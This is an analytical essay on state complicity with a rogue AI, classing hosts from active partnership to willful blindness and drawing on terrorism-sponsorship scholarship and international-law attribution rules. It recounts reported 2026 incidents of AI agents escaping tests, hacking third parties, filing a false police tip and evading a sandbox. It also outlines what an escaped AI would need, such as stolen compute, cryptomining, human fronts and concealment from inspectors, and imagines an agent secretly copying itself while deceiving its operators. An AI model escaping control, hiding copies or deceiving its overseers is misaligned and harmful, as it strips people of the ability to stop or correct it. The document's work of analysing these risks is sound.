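# State complicity with a rogue AI, from active partnership to willful blindness

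## What it means for a state to host an AI outside human control

A rogue AI, or uncontrolled AI, is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or body entitled to direct or stop it. It runs on computers that are located in some country, use that country's electricity and usually belong to someone subject to its laws. A rogue AI's host state is the state on whose territory or computers it runs, whether or not that state knows it.

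The host's government may be helping the AI, may know of it and leave it alone, may suspect its presence and avoid finding out, or may have no way of detecting it. The difference matters to other governments because what they may do to an accomplice differs from what they may do to a victim. Outsiders can find these four cases hard to tell apart, as the long dispute over what Pakistan knew about Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Abbottabad shows. Most of the law and evidence on such questions comes from terrorism, cyber attacks and older disputes between states, and applies to AI only by analogy.

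### What counts as rogue

Policy writers more often speak of "loss of control", which they define in different ways. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. It also describes a US Senate bill of September 2025 with a much looser test, under which a system may qualify if it behaves contrary to instructions or works beyond its intended scope. Read loosely, the bill would cover many ordinary software mishaps. A stricter definition is more useful for the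 question of hosting, because the host government has little to decide if the developer can end the incident by switching the system off.

An AI can be outside human control even if a government could stop it. Almost any government can cut the power to a building it knows about. If it chooses not to, and nobody else with the right to stop the system is doing so, the system is still rogue. If a criminal gang builds an agent (an AI model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) and sends it out to steal, the agent is not rogue, because it is the gang's tool and there are people to arrest.

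In Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), a technology law scholar objects to the word "rogue". The scholar argues that only humans go rogue, and that headlines about rogue agents suggest the companies could have done nothing, when the real fault was a failure to specify what the software may do. That seems a fair criticism of headlines, but the definition used here makes no claim about motive or blame. A system that escaped because its maker was careless still needs computers to run on.

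### The incidents of 2026

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that runs a hub for AI models. Sakellariadis, Miller and Nickel (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days* that there were 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, which OpenAI failed to notice for days.

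Other disclosures followed quickly. Hindustan Times' *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* reports that Anthropic found six occasions on which its models had attacked third parties. According to the same article, OpenAI's models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic meant to keep its models offline but left them connected by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, always allows internet access in its tests and counted 19 attacks on uninvolved people and organizations. AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for its own case and that Google made a similar disclosure.

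By the autumn the targets included public bodies. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (Slashdot, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report of at least four more OpenAI incidents at government and university websites. An OpenAI model also got into Australian government servers. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). The same month a research company, Trajectory Labs, gave a group of agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. About 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server's address and went back to it (AndreyEx, 2026, *Gemini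 AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*).

Most of these cases resemble a rogue AI but don't fully meet the definition. As far as the reports show, each system had an owner who could stop it on noticing what it was doing, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model in the July case. The models were also using forbidden means to pursue assigned tasks, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they were looking for somewhere else to run. The July case comes closest to the definition because, for more than four days, nobody with the authority to stop the models had noticed what they were doing, so nobody was stopping them.

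None of these accounts describes a state protecting a rogue AI, and three news searches on 4 December 2026 found no such case. The closest match was about 1,000 servers carrying AI tools for finding weaknesses in websites, which Japan's computer emergency centre began investigating in October with foreign security companies. UNN's *1,000 servers for AI attacks on websites around the world* places the servers in Japan. LB.ua's *Японія виявила близько тисячі серверів які могли використовувати для кібератак* (2026), which draws on the same Kyodo report, describes an international inquiry led by Japan but does not give the servers' location. In both accounts, investigators believed human attackers were running the tools, so this is a case of human crime. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none exists, because a government working with a rogue AI would keep it secret and a government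 unable to detect one would have nothing to report.

### What a rogue AI would need from a territory

Hosting an AI first requires computers, and the number depends on the system. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* notes that the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in the United States and China, so a very large model can run at full strength in few places. Small models can run in many more, including on household electronics. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or roughly $825 in total. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) reports that the researchers did not build a virus that can infect real homes, and that models of this size can do many of the separate steps of spreading but still make mistakes when they have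 to chain them together. A different model, GLM-5.2, did complete the whole cycle between test machines in a simplified experiment, and Anthropic expects small models to reach similar ability by the end of 2026 if the trend holds.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test suite that breaks the skill of getting onto machines and staying there into parts. The seven leading models tested were good at obtaining computing power from commercial providers but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. In more recent results from another test of self-copying, end-to-end success rose within twelve months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. These were controlled tests, and the experts Live Science consulted thought it was too soon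 to panic.

The computers an AI runs on also need electricity. Fifteen TV boxes use too little for anyone to notice, but a large data centre needs a grid connection and cooling, so a utility, and probably a ministry, has dealt with whoever runs it. This affects what a government can later claim not to have known.

A rogue AI would also need money, unless it can make others pay. A criminal agent that the security firm Symantec caught in a decoy system in 2026 shows how this might work. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, the agent hijacked exposed AI services, installed software that mines cryptocurrency and searched for more access keys, while the victims paid for the computing. Symantec judged that each break-in could fund the next. Live Science also mentions a December 2025 study by Alibaba-linked scientists in China, in which an experimental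 agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

A rogue AI also needs people to replace failed disks, take delivery of hardware or turn up at an office. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list recruiting human help among the warning signs of lost control. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* argues that nobody can prosecute software because it is not a legal person. For the same reason, a rogue AI presumably cannot sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name. It would need legal cover from a person or company acting as a front, or from officials who do not ask questions.

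A system could try to get all this by theft and concealment. The online essay *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that this is slow, because a rogue AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and each task gets in the way of the others. Large training runs, for example, make the AI easier to detect. The essay concludes that an AI partnered with a billionaire would have an advantage over one acting alone. If so, a government should be a more useful partner than a billionaire, since it can supply power and premises and also decide who inspects them. The argument is speculative, and it assumes a far more capable system than any in the 2026 incidents. A small model running on stolen computing time may not need a protector.

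### One host among many

Software is easy to copy, so a rogue AI need not be in one place. In the July incident, the models ran code on computing space that a customer of a cloud company, Modal Labs, had left open to anyone on the internet, so the developer, the target and the computers running the code can be in three different countries. The model itself can also be split across borders. Each of the TV boxes held only part of the model, so if the boxes were spread across fifteen countries, no country would have a working copy, though the model would run more slowly.

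If a rogue AI has copies in many countries, a government that wipes the one on its own territory may achieve very little, which gives a reluctant government an excuse not to act. Finding a copy in a country is also poor evidence that its government is complicit. If copies turn up in thirty countries, most of those governments are probably just unlucky. One might be sheltering the AI while the rest know nothing about it.

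### Three questions and four degrees

Sorting the hosts takes three questions. What does the state know? What could it do? What does it do?

| Degree | What does the state know? | What could it do? | What does it do? | In one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active partnership | It knows of the rogue AI | Give or withhold help | Helps, usually in exchange for something | The government supplies something the system needs and generally gets something back. |
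| Toleration | It knows of the rogue AI | Act against it | Neither helps nor acts | The government has decided, openly or by default, to let the system run. |
| Willful blindness | It suspects, without confirmation | Find out | Deliberately avoids finding out | The government keeps itself ignorant so that it need not act or answer for not acting. |
| Inability | It does not know | Too little to detect the system | Nothing, and it has not avoided knowing | The government is a host in the way that the owner of an infected computer is. |

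The degrees run roughly from most to least blameworthy, but some cases fall between the rows. A state may know of a rogue AI but lack the strength to remove it. This is neither toleration, which involves a choice, nor inability, which here means being unable to detect the AI. Such a state can still ask for help, and whether it does is good evidence of whether it wants the AI gone. Another state may have had the means to look for a rogue AI but never thought to. It was not willfully blind, because it suspected nothing, but the law may still treat it as having known because it should have known. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge.

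### Knowing that it is there and knowing what it is

"Knows" in the table covers both the fact that a certain system is running on the territory and the fact that nobody controls it. A government can easily know the first without the second, because from outside a rogue AI may look like a paying customer of a data centre or like ordinary hackers.

The 2026 incidents show that observers can detect an AI agent's activity before they can establish which model it is or whether a human is directing it. Hugging Face described the break-in publicly on 15 July, but it became clear that no human had ordered the attack only when OpenAI came forward the following week, as Sakellariadis and colleagues report. Epoch AI watched the October agents closely enough to open a message line for them, yet still could not confirm for itself which model they were. Observers can also mistake a human-directed agent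 for a rogue one. The criminal agent Symantec described had permission to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and someone who saw only its behaviour might well have called it rogue. Symantec could tell that it was acting on human instructions because the agent had passed those instructions in full to the decoy.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was behind it. They learned only in the second half, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. If China was responsible,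 the players saw an act of war and wanted to act before China did in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They judged that they could not do both. The players represented the country that was attacked, but a host government would start from the same sort of evidence and might misread it in the same way.

A state counts as knowingly partnering with or tolerating a rogue AI only if it knows both that the AI's servers exist and that no human is in charge of them. A government that has seen the servers but sincerely believes they belong to a business is not tolerating a rogue AI. If it begins to doubt that anyone is in charge and deliberately avoids asking, it is willfully blind. If it asks but lacks the skill to tell, its position is much closer to inability, even though it knew about the servers.

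## States that know: active partnership and toleration

A government that actively partners with a rogue AI and one that tolerates it know the same facts, so they differ only in whether they help the AI.

It will often be easy to tell whether a state is helping a rogue AI or only tolerating it. A government that builds a data centre for the AI is helping, while one that leaves an existing data centre alone is tolerating it. But an AI that uses electricity, money and premises will deal with the state regularly, and some of those dealings could be seen as either help or ordinary business. Governments have had the same trouble classifying state support for terrorists and hackers, and two scales made for those cases are a reasonable place to start.

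### Passive sponsors of terrorism

*Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman, 2005) distinguishes governments that help terrorists from governments that let others help them. An active sponsor deliberately assists a group, often with arms, money, training or sanctuary. A passive sponsor knowingly allows a group to raise money, recruit or find sanctuary on its territory but does not aid it directly. Under passive sponsorship, the help often comes from political parties, wealthy merchants or others with no formal tie to the government. Byman's definition of passive sponsorship excludes governments that try to crush a group and fail, as Spain did with the Basques. It also excludes governments that don't know about the support, and Byman gives the example of Indonesia and al-Qaeda before 2001.

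Toleration of a rogue AI would probably look much like passive sponsorship. A data-centre owner, a bank or the directors of a front company would help the AI directly, and the government would know and not stop them. The match isn't perfect, because both of Byman's definitions include sanctuary, which a regime can either grant or merely let a group enjoy. A safe place to run is most of what a rogue AI needs, so it matters a good deal whether the government offered the place or just failed to close it.

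Byman also counts a government as a passive sponsor if it has chosen not to develop the capacity to stop the support. Before September 2001, Saudi Arabia had no system for regulating finance and did not oversee its charities. Because it did not tax its citizens, it often lacked the basic financial data that such controls need. Byman attributes this partly to priorities, since the weaknesses had long been known and the royal family made little effort to fix them. The same reasoning seems right for AI. If a government knows about a rogue AI and declines to train anyone who could remove it, it is tolerating the AI, even if it could not have done much on any given day.

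Some passive sponsors are democracies. France let Basque separatists and various Middle Eastern groups operate in the 1980s, and US administrations tolerated private fundraising for the Irish Republican Army. The Wilson Center's *Turning a Blind Eye*, a summary of a talk by Byman, gives his reasons why governments do this. The public may sympathize with the group, or the government may think the group poses little threat to it and that a crackdown would cause a backlash. The government may also lose little by tolerating the group, and even gain a strategic advantage. A rogue AI is unlikely to have much of a public following, but a government could easily conclude that an AI that attacks only foreigners is no threat to it, and that it would lose nothing by leaving the AI alone.

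Saudi Arabia changed course mostly when it became a target itself. It cooperated more with the United States after the attacks of September 2001, but according to Byman its efforts increased far more after bombings in the kingdom killed 34 people in May 2003. If states that host a rogue AI behave the same way, they will tend to tolerate it until it harms them, so a capable AI has a good reason to avoid harming its host.

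US law distinguishes less sharply between helping terrorists and tolerating them. Reeves (2011), in *A New Typology for State-Sponsored International Terrorism*, quotes a provision under which a state counts as supporting terrorism if it knowingly "allows, tolerates, or disregards" the use of its territory as a sanctuary. Reeves thinks US policy is too binary, because a state is either on the official list of sponsors or off it, and proposes a spectrum from incapacity through toleration, support and sponsorship to direct control.

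### Healey's ten steps

*Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) ranks a state's responsibility for a cyber attack on a finer, ten-step scale, as part of an argument for holding states responsible without first tracing the attacking machines. Healey had human attackers in mind, so the last column below extends the scale to rogue AI by analogy.

| Healey's step | What the government does | Nearest case for a rogue AI |
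|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | The host is acting against the AI |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Would stop the attack but cannot | The host knows but is too weak to act |
| State-ignored | Knows of the attack and, as policy, does nothing | Toleration |
| State-encouraged | Leaves outsiders in control but urges them on | Toleration, unless the encouragement is of some use to the AI |
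| State-shaped | Leaves outsiders in control but gives some support | Active partnership |
| State-coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details | Active partnership |
| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf | Active partnership if the AI is free to refuse |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has cyber forces that attack without its leaders' approval | A system of the state's own that has escaped its control |
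| State-executed | Attacks with cyber forces under its control | The AI is not rogue |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together | Active partnership if the AI is one of the outsiders |

The scale measures how close a government is to a particular attack, so it only partly fits hosting. A state could give a rogue AI a lot of computing power, take no interest in whom it attacks, and rank no higher than "state-shaped". Encouragement also matters less to an AI. Official praise can bring a group of patriotic hackers recruits and a sense of safety, but it gives an AI very little unless the AI takes it as a promise that the police will stay away.

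Healey's scale also has no step for a government that suspects an attack and takes care not to confirm it. At "state-ignored", the government knows about the attack and is unwilling to act. One step down, at "state-prohibited-but-inadequate", the government is cooperative but unable to stop the attack. A government that avoids confirming its suspicions lacks the knowledge that the higher step requires and the good faith that the lower one requires. One could stretch "state-ignored" to cover it, since a government can ignore warning signs as well as attacks. But the step would then mix governments that know with governments that do not, and the difference may determine what they can honestly deny.

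Byman and Reeves both leave out willful blindness. Byman's passive sponsor acts knowingly, and Reeves's spectrum goes straight from incapacity to toleration. Even "disregards" in the US provision, which sounds as if it covers willful blindness, applies only to a government with knowledge. The gap may have mattered less for the attacks these writers had in mind, because the victim of a bombing or a large cyberattack can usually alert the government it suspects of hosting the attackers, and that government then knows. A rogue AI that stays quiet might run for months before anyone had a reason to alert its host government.

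### Cases near the line

A state-owned utility that sells electricity to a rogue AI's front company is helping the AI, even at the standard price, just as an arms dealer who charges the market rate is still arming the customer. The sale could be seen as toleration because the company gets no special treatment, but the AI cannot run without electricity, and the supply is no less useful to it at a fair price.

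The price is a clue to the government's motive, but a better test is whether somebody in authority decided to supply the AI while knowing what it was. If the utility signed the contract years ago, and the few officials who know about the AI have not told the utility, the government is tolerating the AI. If those officials approve a new connection, or move the AI ahead of other customers in the queue, they are helping it. A state utility whose own managers find out and keep supplying the AI is harder to classify, but this probably counts as help too, since they could cut off the supply. If the utility is private and the government merely lets it carry on, the government is tolerating the AI and is a passive sponsor in Byman's sense.

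International law may be more lenient here. It generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, so the company's conduct counts as the state's only if the company was exercising governmental authority or the state was using its ownership to bring about the result.

A warning before an inspection is an easier case. It requires almost nothing of the government and may help the AI more than a year of electricity. If an official tells the front company that inspectors are coming on Thursday, the AI can move its copies and wipe its logs by Wednesday. A government that gives this help is a partner. Healey is more lenient and allows that a "state-ignored" government may tip off the attackers. That makes sense on a scale of closeness to the attack, because the official who gives the warning doesn't help choose the target. It makes less sense for hosting, where the main question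 is whether the AI keeps running. If one official gave the warning without telling anyone else in the government, though, it is unclear whether the state did anything at all.

An unspoken bargain is harder to classify. The AI never interferes with the host's banks or power grid, the police never visit its servers, and neither side has ever mentioned an arrangement. This is still toleration as long as the government's whole contribution is to do nothing. Each side gets something it wants, and being left alone is very valuable to the AI, but every tolerated AI is left alone, so counting that as help would make every case of toleration a partnership. The government becomes a partner once it pays, supplies or protects the AI to keep the peace.

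Outsiders would also struggle to prove that such a bargain existed. An AI might leave its host alone out of ordinary caution, and the host might do nothing because it has other worries. Byman describes a real dispute of this sort. Simon Henderson, a critic of the Saudi government, claims that after bombings in Riyadh in 1995, two Saudi ministers paid bin Laden not to attack inside the kingdom. Byman finds the claim hard to judge because people who make it give almost no specifics, and the official US inquiry into the September 2001 attacks found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution or its senior officials had funded al-Qaeda. But Byman accepts that Saudi Arabia paid protection money to Palestinian groups that had threatened to kill members of the regime. By the test above, those payments count as help, even though the Saudis presumably made them reluctantly.

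A government can also become an active partner through blackmail. An AI might have broken into the host's power grid, or hold files that would bring down its president, and demand computing power in return for doing no harm. A government that agrees meets the definition of active partnership, because it knows what it is dealing with and is giving help in exchange for something. The degrees of complicity describe what a government knows and does, so the label applies even if it sounds unfair to the victim of a threat. A foreign country under attack from the AI suffers the same harm whether the host helped out of greed or fear. Fear is still a reason to blame the host less, and perhaps to offer it help before threatening it.

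If the AI demands only to be left alone, whether the government is tolerating it depends on whether the government really could have acted. A government that could remove the AI, even though doing so would cause a scandal, is tolerating it. If removal would leave the whole country without electricity for months, the government is closer to a state that knows but is too weak to act.

A blackmailed state might try several legal excuses, but none fits well. Under the rules on state responsibility, coercion means coercion by another state. Force majeure requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible for a state to meet its obligation, and a threat usually only makes that very difficult. Necessity is more promising because it covers a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. However, it fails if the act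 seriously harms an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or if the host state helped cause the danger. A government that tolerated the AI for two years before the first threat would have trouble showing that it had not helped cause the danger.

### When an AI's attack becomes the state's act

A victim of the AI will want to know whether it can treat the attack as the host state's own act. This is the legal question of attribution, and the main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, adopted. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act if an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles set out what follows when a state breaks its obligations, but not what those obligations are.

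The articles are not a treaty, but *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) reports that states, courts and scholars widely accept the rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Two Chinese and two European lawyers wrote the paper, so their agreement on most of the law carries some weight. The paper also gives a usefully narrow account of Article 8, the rule that matters most when a state works through outsiders.

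Article 8 treats the conduct of "a person or group of persons" as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simplest case. The state asks for a particular operation and the outsider carries it out, but anything the outsider does beyond what it was asked to do is not the state's act. Direction, which courts have discussed less, suggests a continuing relationship led by the state. Most of the debate has been about how much control is enough.

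In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to treat abuses by the contras, a rebel force fighting its government with American backing, as acts of the United States. The Court refused because, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarizes the ruling, it was not enough to finance, organize and equip a force, select its targets and plan its operation as a whole. The United States would have needed effective control over the particular operations in which the abuses took place. Chen and colleagues conclude that in cyberspace, a state can harbour hackers, fund them, give them tools and tolerate what they do without making their conduct its own under Article 8.

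A host could therefore give a rogue AI a building, a power line and a list of targets, and the AI's attacks would probably still not be the host's acts. The host could cut the electricity at any moment, and Chen and colleagues do include the ability to frustrate an operation in their account of effective control. But they also require the state to exercise control over the operation from start to finish, and being able to cut the electricity is only a small part of that. The *Nicaragua* judgment also rejected the argument that a force's dependence on a state is enough by itself.

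In the *Tadić* case (1999), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser standard. It held that overall control of an organized armed group was enough, meaning that the state supported the group and helped plan or coordinate its activities. Chen and colleagues think this standard might suit cyber operations better, because states often keep their involvement just below the level of effective control. But they consider it premature to say that the law has changed, and they note that many hacker groups are too loosely organized to meet the test. A rogue AI with a hundred coordinated copies might be organized enough, though nobody has suggested that it would be an armed group.

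An active partner may still be responsible for its own help, because that help may be unlawful. In *Nicaragua* the Court held the United States responsible for its own support for the contras. It treated arming and training them as a use of force, and supplying money as unlawful intervention but not as force. Giving an AI electricity and computing time looks more like supplying money than weapons, while giving it a tool for hacking hospitals would be closer to arming it. The analogy is imperfect, because unlawful intervention involves coercing another state, and an AI that steals cryptocurrency is not obviously coercing anyone.

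### Taking over another's act

A state can also make an outsider's conduct its own after the fact if it "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct under Article 11. The standard example is the US embassy in Tehran, which militants seized along with its staff in November 1979. In its 1980 judgment, the International Court of Justice split the events into two phases.

In the first phase the militants were not acting for Iran, so the seizure itself was not an act of the Iranian state. Iran was still in breach of its duty to protect the embassy. The Court found that the authorities knew of this duty, knew from the embassy's appeals that they needed to act urgently, had the means to act and completely failed to do so. These findings are very close to the definition of toleration. In the second phase Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to continue it.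 The Court held that from then on the occupation was an act of the Iranian state and the militants were its agents.

A state hosting a rogue AI could go through the same two phases, but it would have to be unusually open about adopting the AI's operations. Chen and colleagues say that adoption must be clear and explicit and come from the highest level of government, and that approving of an operation or benefiting from it is not enough, so a secret partner would not meet the test. They also mention a broader suggestion, that a state may adopt a private operation by using its cyber capabilities to shield it from attempts to stop it. If that is right, a government that defended a rogue AI's servers against foreign efforts to shut them down might also be adopting the AI's attacks as its own, which would leave it in a worse legal position than a government that had only paid for the AI's electricity.

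The embassy case is a limited guide to toleration in general, because Iran's duty to protect diplomats was specific and written into treaties, and the danger was plainly visible in the capital. The victim of a rogue AI would have to rely on a state's more general duty, which the same court recognized in *Corfu Channel*, not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states.

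### Rules written for people and for states

Article 16 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers complicity, but only when a state aids "another State". The aiding state is responsible if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful had it committed the act itself. The International Law Commission placed this rule among exceptional cases in which one state is responsible for the conduct of another, and it wrote no equivalent rule for aid to private groups. A rogue AI is not a state, so the article does not cover a host state's aid to it.

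Courts can sometimes work around this limit. When Bosnia accused Serbia of complicity in genocide by Bosnian Serb forces, the International Court of Justice noted in 2007 that Article 16 did not directly apply, but still used it as a guide to what complicity means. It could do this because the Genocide Convention itself forbids complicity. No treaty forbids complicity with a rogue AI. But Article 16 could apply to a second government that helps the first. If one country unlawfully hosts a rogue AI and a neighbour knowingly sells the host government the chips to run it, the neighbour is aiding a state.

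The wording of Article 8 raises a similar problem, because an AI is not a person either. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), by Rohit Gupta, argues that "organs", "entities" and "groups of persons" in the articles all refer to the humans behind the conduct. It rejects the scholar Jaemin Lee's suggestion that a state could make an AI one of its organs by delegating authority to it. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) also proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, much like its organs, if a state ever fields them. Gupta sees this as a proposal for new law that has no basis in existing law.

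Most lawyers writing in 2026 are less troubled. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) both avoid the problem by relying on Article 4, under which a state answers for whatever its own organs do. If a military cyber command fields the system, it doesn't matter whether a human or a machine carried out the act. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, reaches a similar result on different grounds, arguing that a state which deploys an AI takes on responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) also treats wrongful acts involving AI as the state's responsibility. Chen and colleagues are more cautious and warn that AI may obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required.

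The confident answers seem right for the systems they address, which a state has chosen to use, but they help much less with a rogue AI, which no government has deployed. A host that merely gives the AI space and power hasn't made it part of its armed forces, so Article 4 covers the help its officials give but not the AI's attacks. Effective control under Article 8 is an even worse fit, whether or not an AI is a person, because an AI whose operations the host really controlled would hardly be rogue.

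A partner government might also ask the AI for an occasional favour, such as breaking into a neighbour's foreign ministry, and the AI, though free to refuse, might agree. If a human hacker agreed, this would clearly count as acting on the state's instructions under Article 8. A court that took "person" literally would have to find the state not responsible, which would be absurd, or find another route. It could extend Article 8 by analogy. More simply, it could treat the AI as a tool the official used, which would make the break-in the official's own act and therefore the state's. It is a bit of a stretch to call an AI a tool when it can refuse, but a court would probably prefer that to attributing the break-in to no one.

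Article 11 is the easiest to apply to a rogue AI, at least on its wording, because it refers to "conduct" and doesn't mention persons. Gupta would presumably reply that the whole system assumes human conduct. If a government instructs someone around the AI, such as the director of its front company or a technician it has hired, Article 8 applies to that person in the usual way.

A few lawyers do consider states that have neither built nor used the AI. According to an analysis in Just Security, international law arguably requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, including when the harm comes from malfunctions. Gupta also falls back on a duty to prevent harm by rogue autonomous systems. He admits that lawyers have mostly understood the duty to prevent cross-border harm as covering physical consequences, and that a state may be able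 to plead that it did its best. A state that knows about the AI and does nothing would find it hard to make that plea credibly.

### The deceived partner

Some governments may help a rogue AI without knowing that it is one. Suppose a military cyber command runs an AI agent to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. The agent does its assigned work, but it has also copied itself to servers its operators don't know about and uses the command's access for its own ends. The officers keep supplying it with hardware, electricity and stolen passwords because they believe it obeys them.

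This government may be giving the AI more help than any knowing partner would dare to, but it is not an active partner, because it doesn't know that the system is out of control. Unless its officers have doubts and avoid checking them, the case belongs with inability, even though the government pays all the AI's bills.

A government deceived by a rogue AI may bear more legal responsibility than one that knowingly helps it. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the state's conduct, and under Article 7 this holds even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. If the agent counts as part of the cyber command's operation, the agent's unauthorized attacks are the state's acts, whatever the officers believed. By contrast, a government that knowingly rents a hall to a rogue AI and asks no favours of it is responsible only for the help it gives.

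Lawyers disagree about whether Article 7 goes that far. Gupta thinks it covers a human commander who exceeds orders but not an AI that does so. He also describes a dispute about fully autonomous systems. Bérénice Boutin would not hold the state responsible when such a system goes beyond its mandate, because in her view the causal link to the commander's decision is too thin. Paola Gaeta would, because a state actor deployed it. Marques's foreseeability test would often support Gaeta's result. A military that deployed an agent without close monitoring could hardly call an escape unforeseeable after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI failed to notice for days that its models had escaped a test.

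Gaeta's side of the argument seems stronger, mainly because if deception were a complete defence, every government caught using an AI for a deniable attack would claim that the AI had tricked it. The state also chose to run the system and hoped to gain from it, while the victim had no say. The deceived state can still argue that it made an honest and reasonable mistake. A wrongful act requires the breach of an international obligation as well as attribution, and some obligations may allow for such mistakes. How far they do is unsettled, and there is little law on the question for the use of force.

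A government's internal records would be the best evidence of whether it was deceived, since they should show what it authorized the system to do, but outsiders may never see them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that nothing in the law of attribution requires such a record to reach a legislature, an independent overseer or the public. It also describes a delay between a system's authorization and the attack, which lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. A commander could cite that delay whether or not the denial was true.

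A state's responsibility changes if it didn't know it was hiring a rogue AI. Suppose an intelligence agency pays a group it believes to be foreign hackers to copy one company's files, but the group is a rogue AI that then wipes the company's servers. The AI was never part of the state, so Article 4 does not apply. If Article 8 applies by analogy, the copying is the state's act because the agency requested it. The wiping probably isn't, because it went beyond the instructions and the agency had no control over the operation.

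In either case, deception excuses a government only while it lasts. Once the officers learn that the agent has been working for itself, their next delivery of hardware is active partnership. If they stop the deliveries but leave running hidden copies that they could remove, they are tolerating the agent.

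## States that avoid knowing: willful blindness

A government that knows about a rogue AI has to decide how to respond, and may have to answer for its decision. It can try to avoid both by making sure it never knows for certain. Criminal defendants have long tried the same thing, and courts respond with the doctrine of willful blindness. The doctrine emerged in England around the 1860s, according to a US Supreme Court judgment reproduced on FindLaw. In 1882 an American judge told a jury that a person may not "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then plead that he saw nothing.

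Lawyers usually call deliberately avoiding knowledge of an incriminating fact "willful blindness". Simons (2022) lists several other names, including willful ignorance, conscious avoidance and the "ostrich" instruction, and notes that every version requires at least a suspicion that the fact exists. Courts have disagreed about what else is required.

### The two conditions

The Supreme Court set out its test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, had agreed to supply fryers to SEB's American competitor Sunbeam. Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where they carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patents, but didn't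 tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and cleared the product.

Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the American sales it was encouraging infringed a patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew this before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about a lawsuit. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too loose but upheld the verdict, by eight votes to one, because the jury could easily have found Pentalpha willfully blind. Under the Court's test, a defendant is willfully blind if he:

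1. believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The first condition concerns what the defendant actually believed, so it isn't enough that a sensible person would have been suspicious. The Court inferred Pentalpha's belief from its market research, from how closely it had copied the fryer, and from the experience of its president, an inventor with numerous US patents who knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. For the second condition, the strongest evidence was that he hadn't told the lawyer about the copying. The justices could think of no reason for this except to let him claim plausible deniability later.

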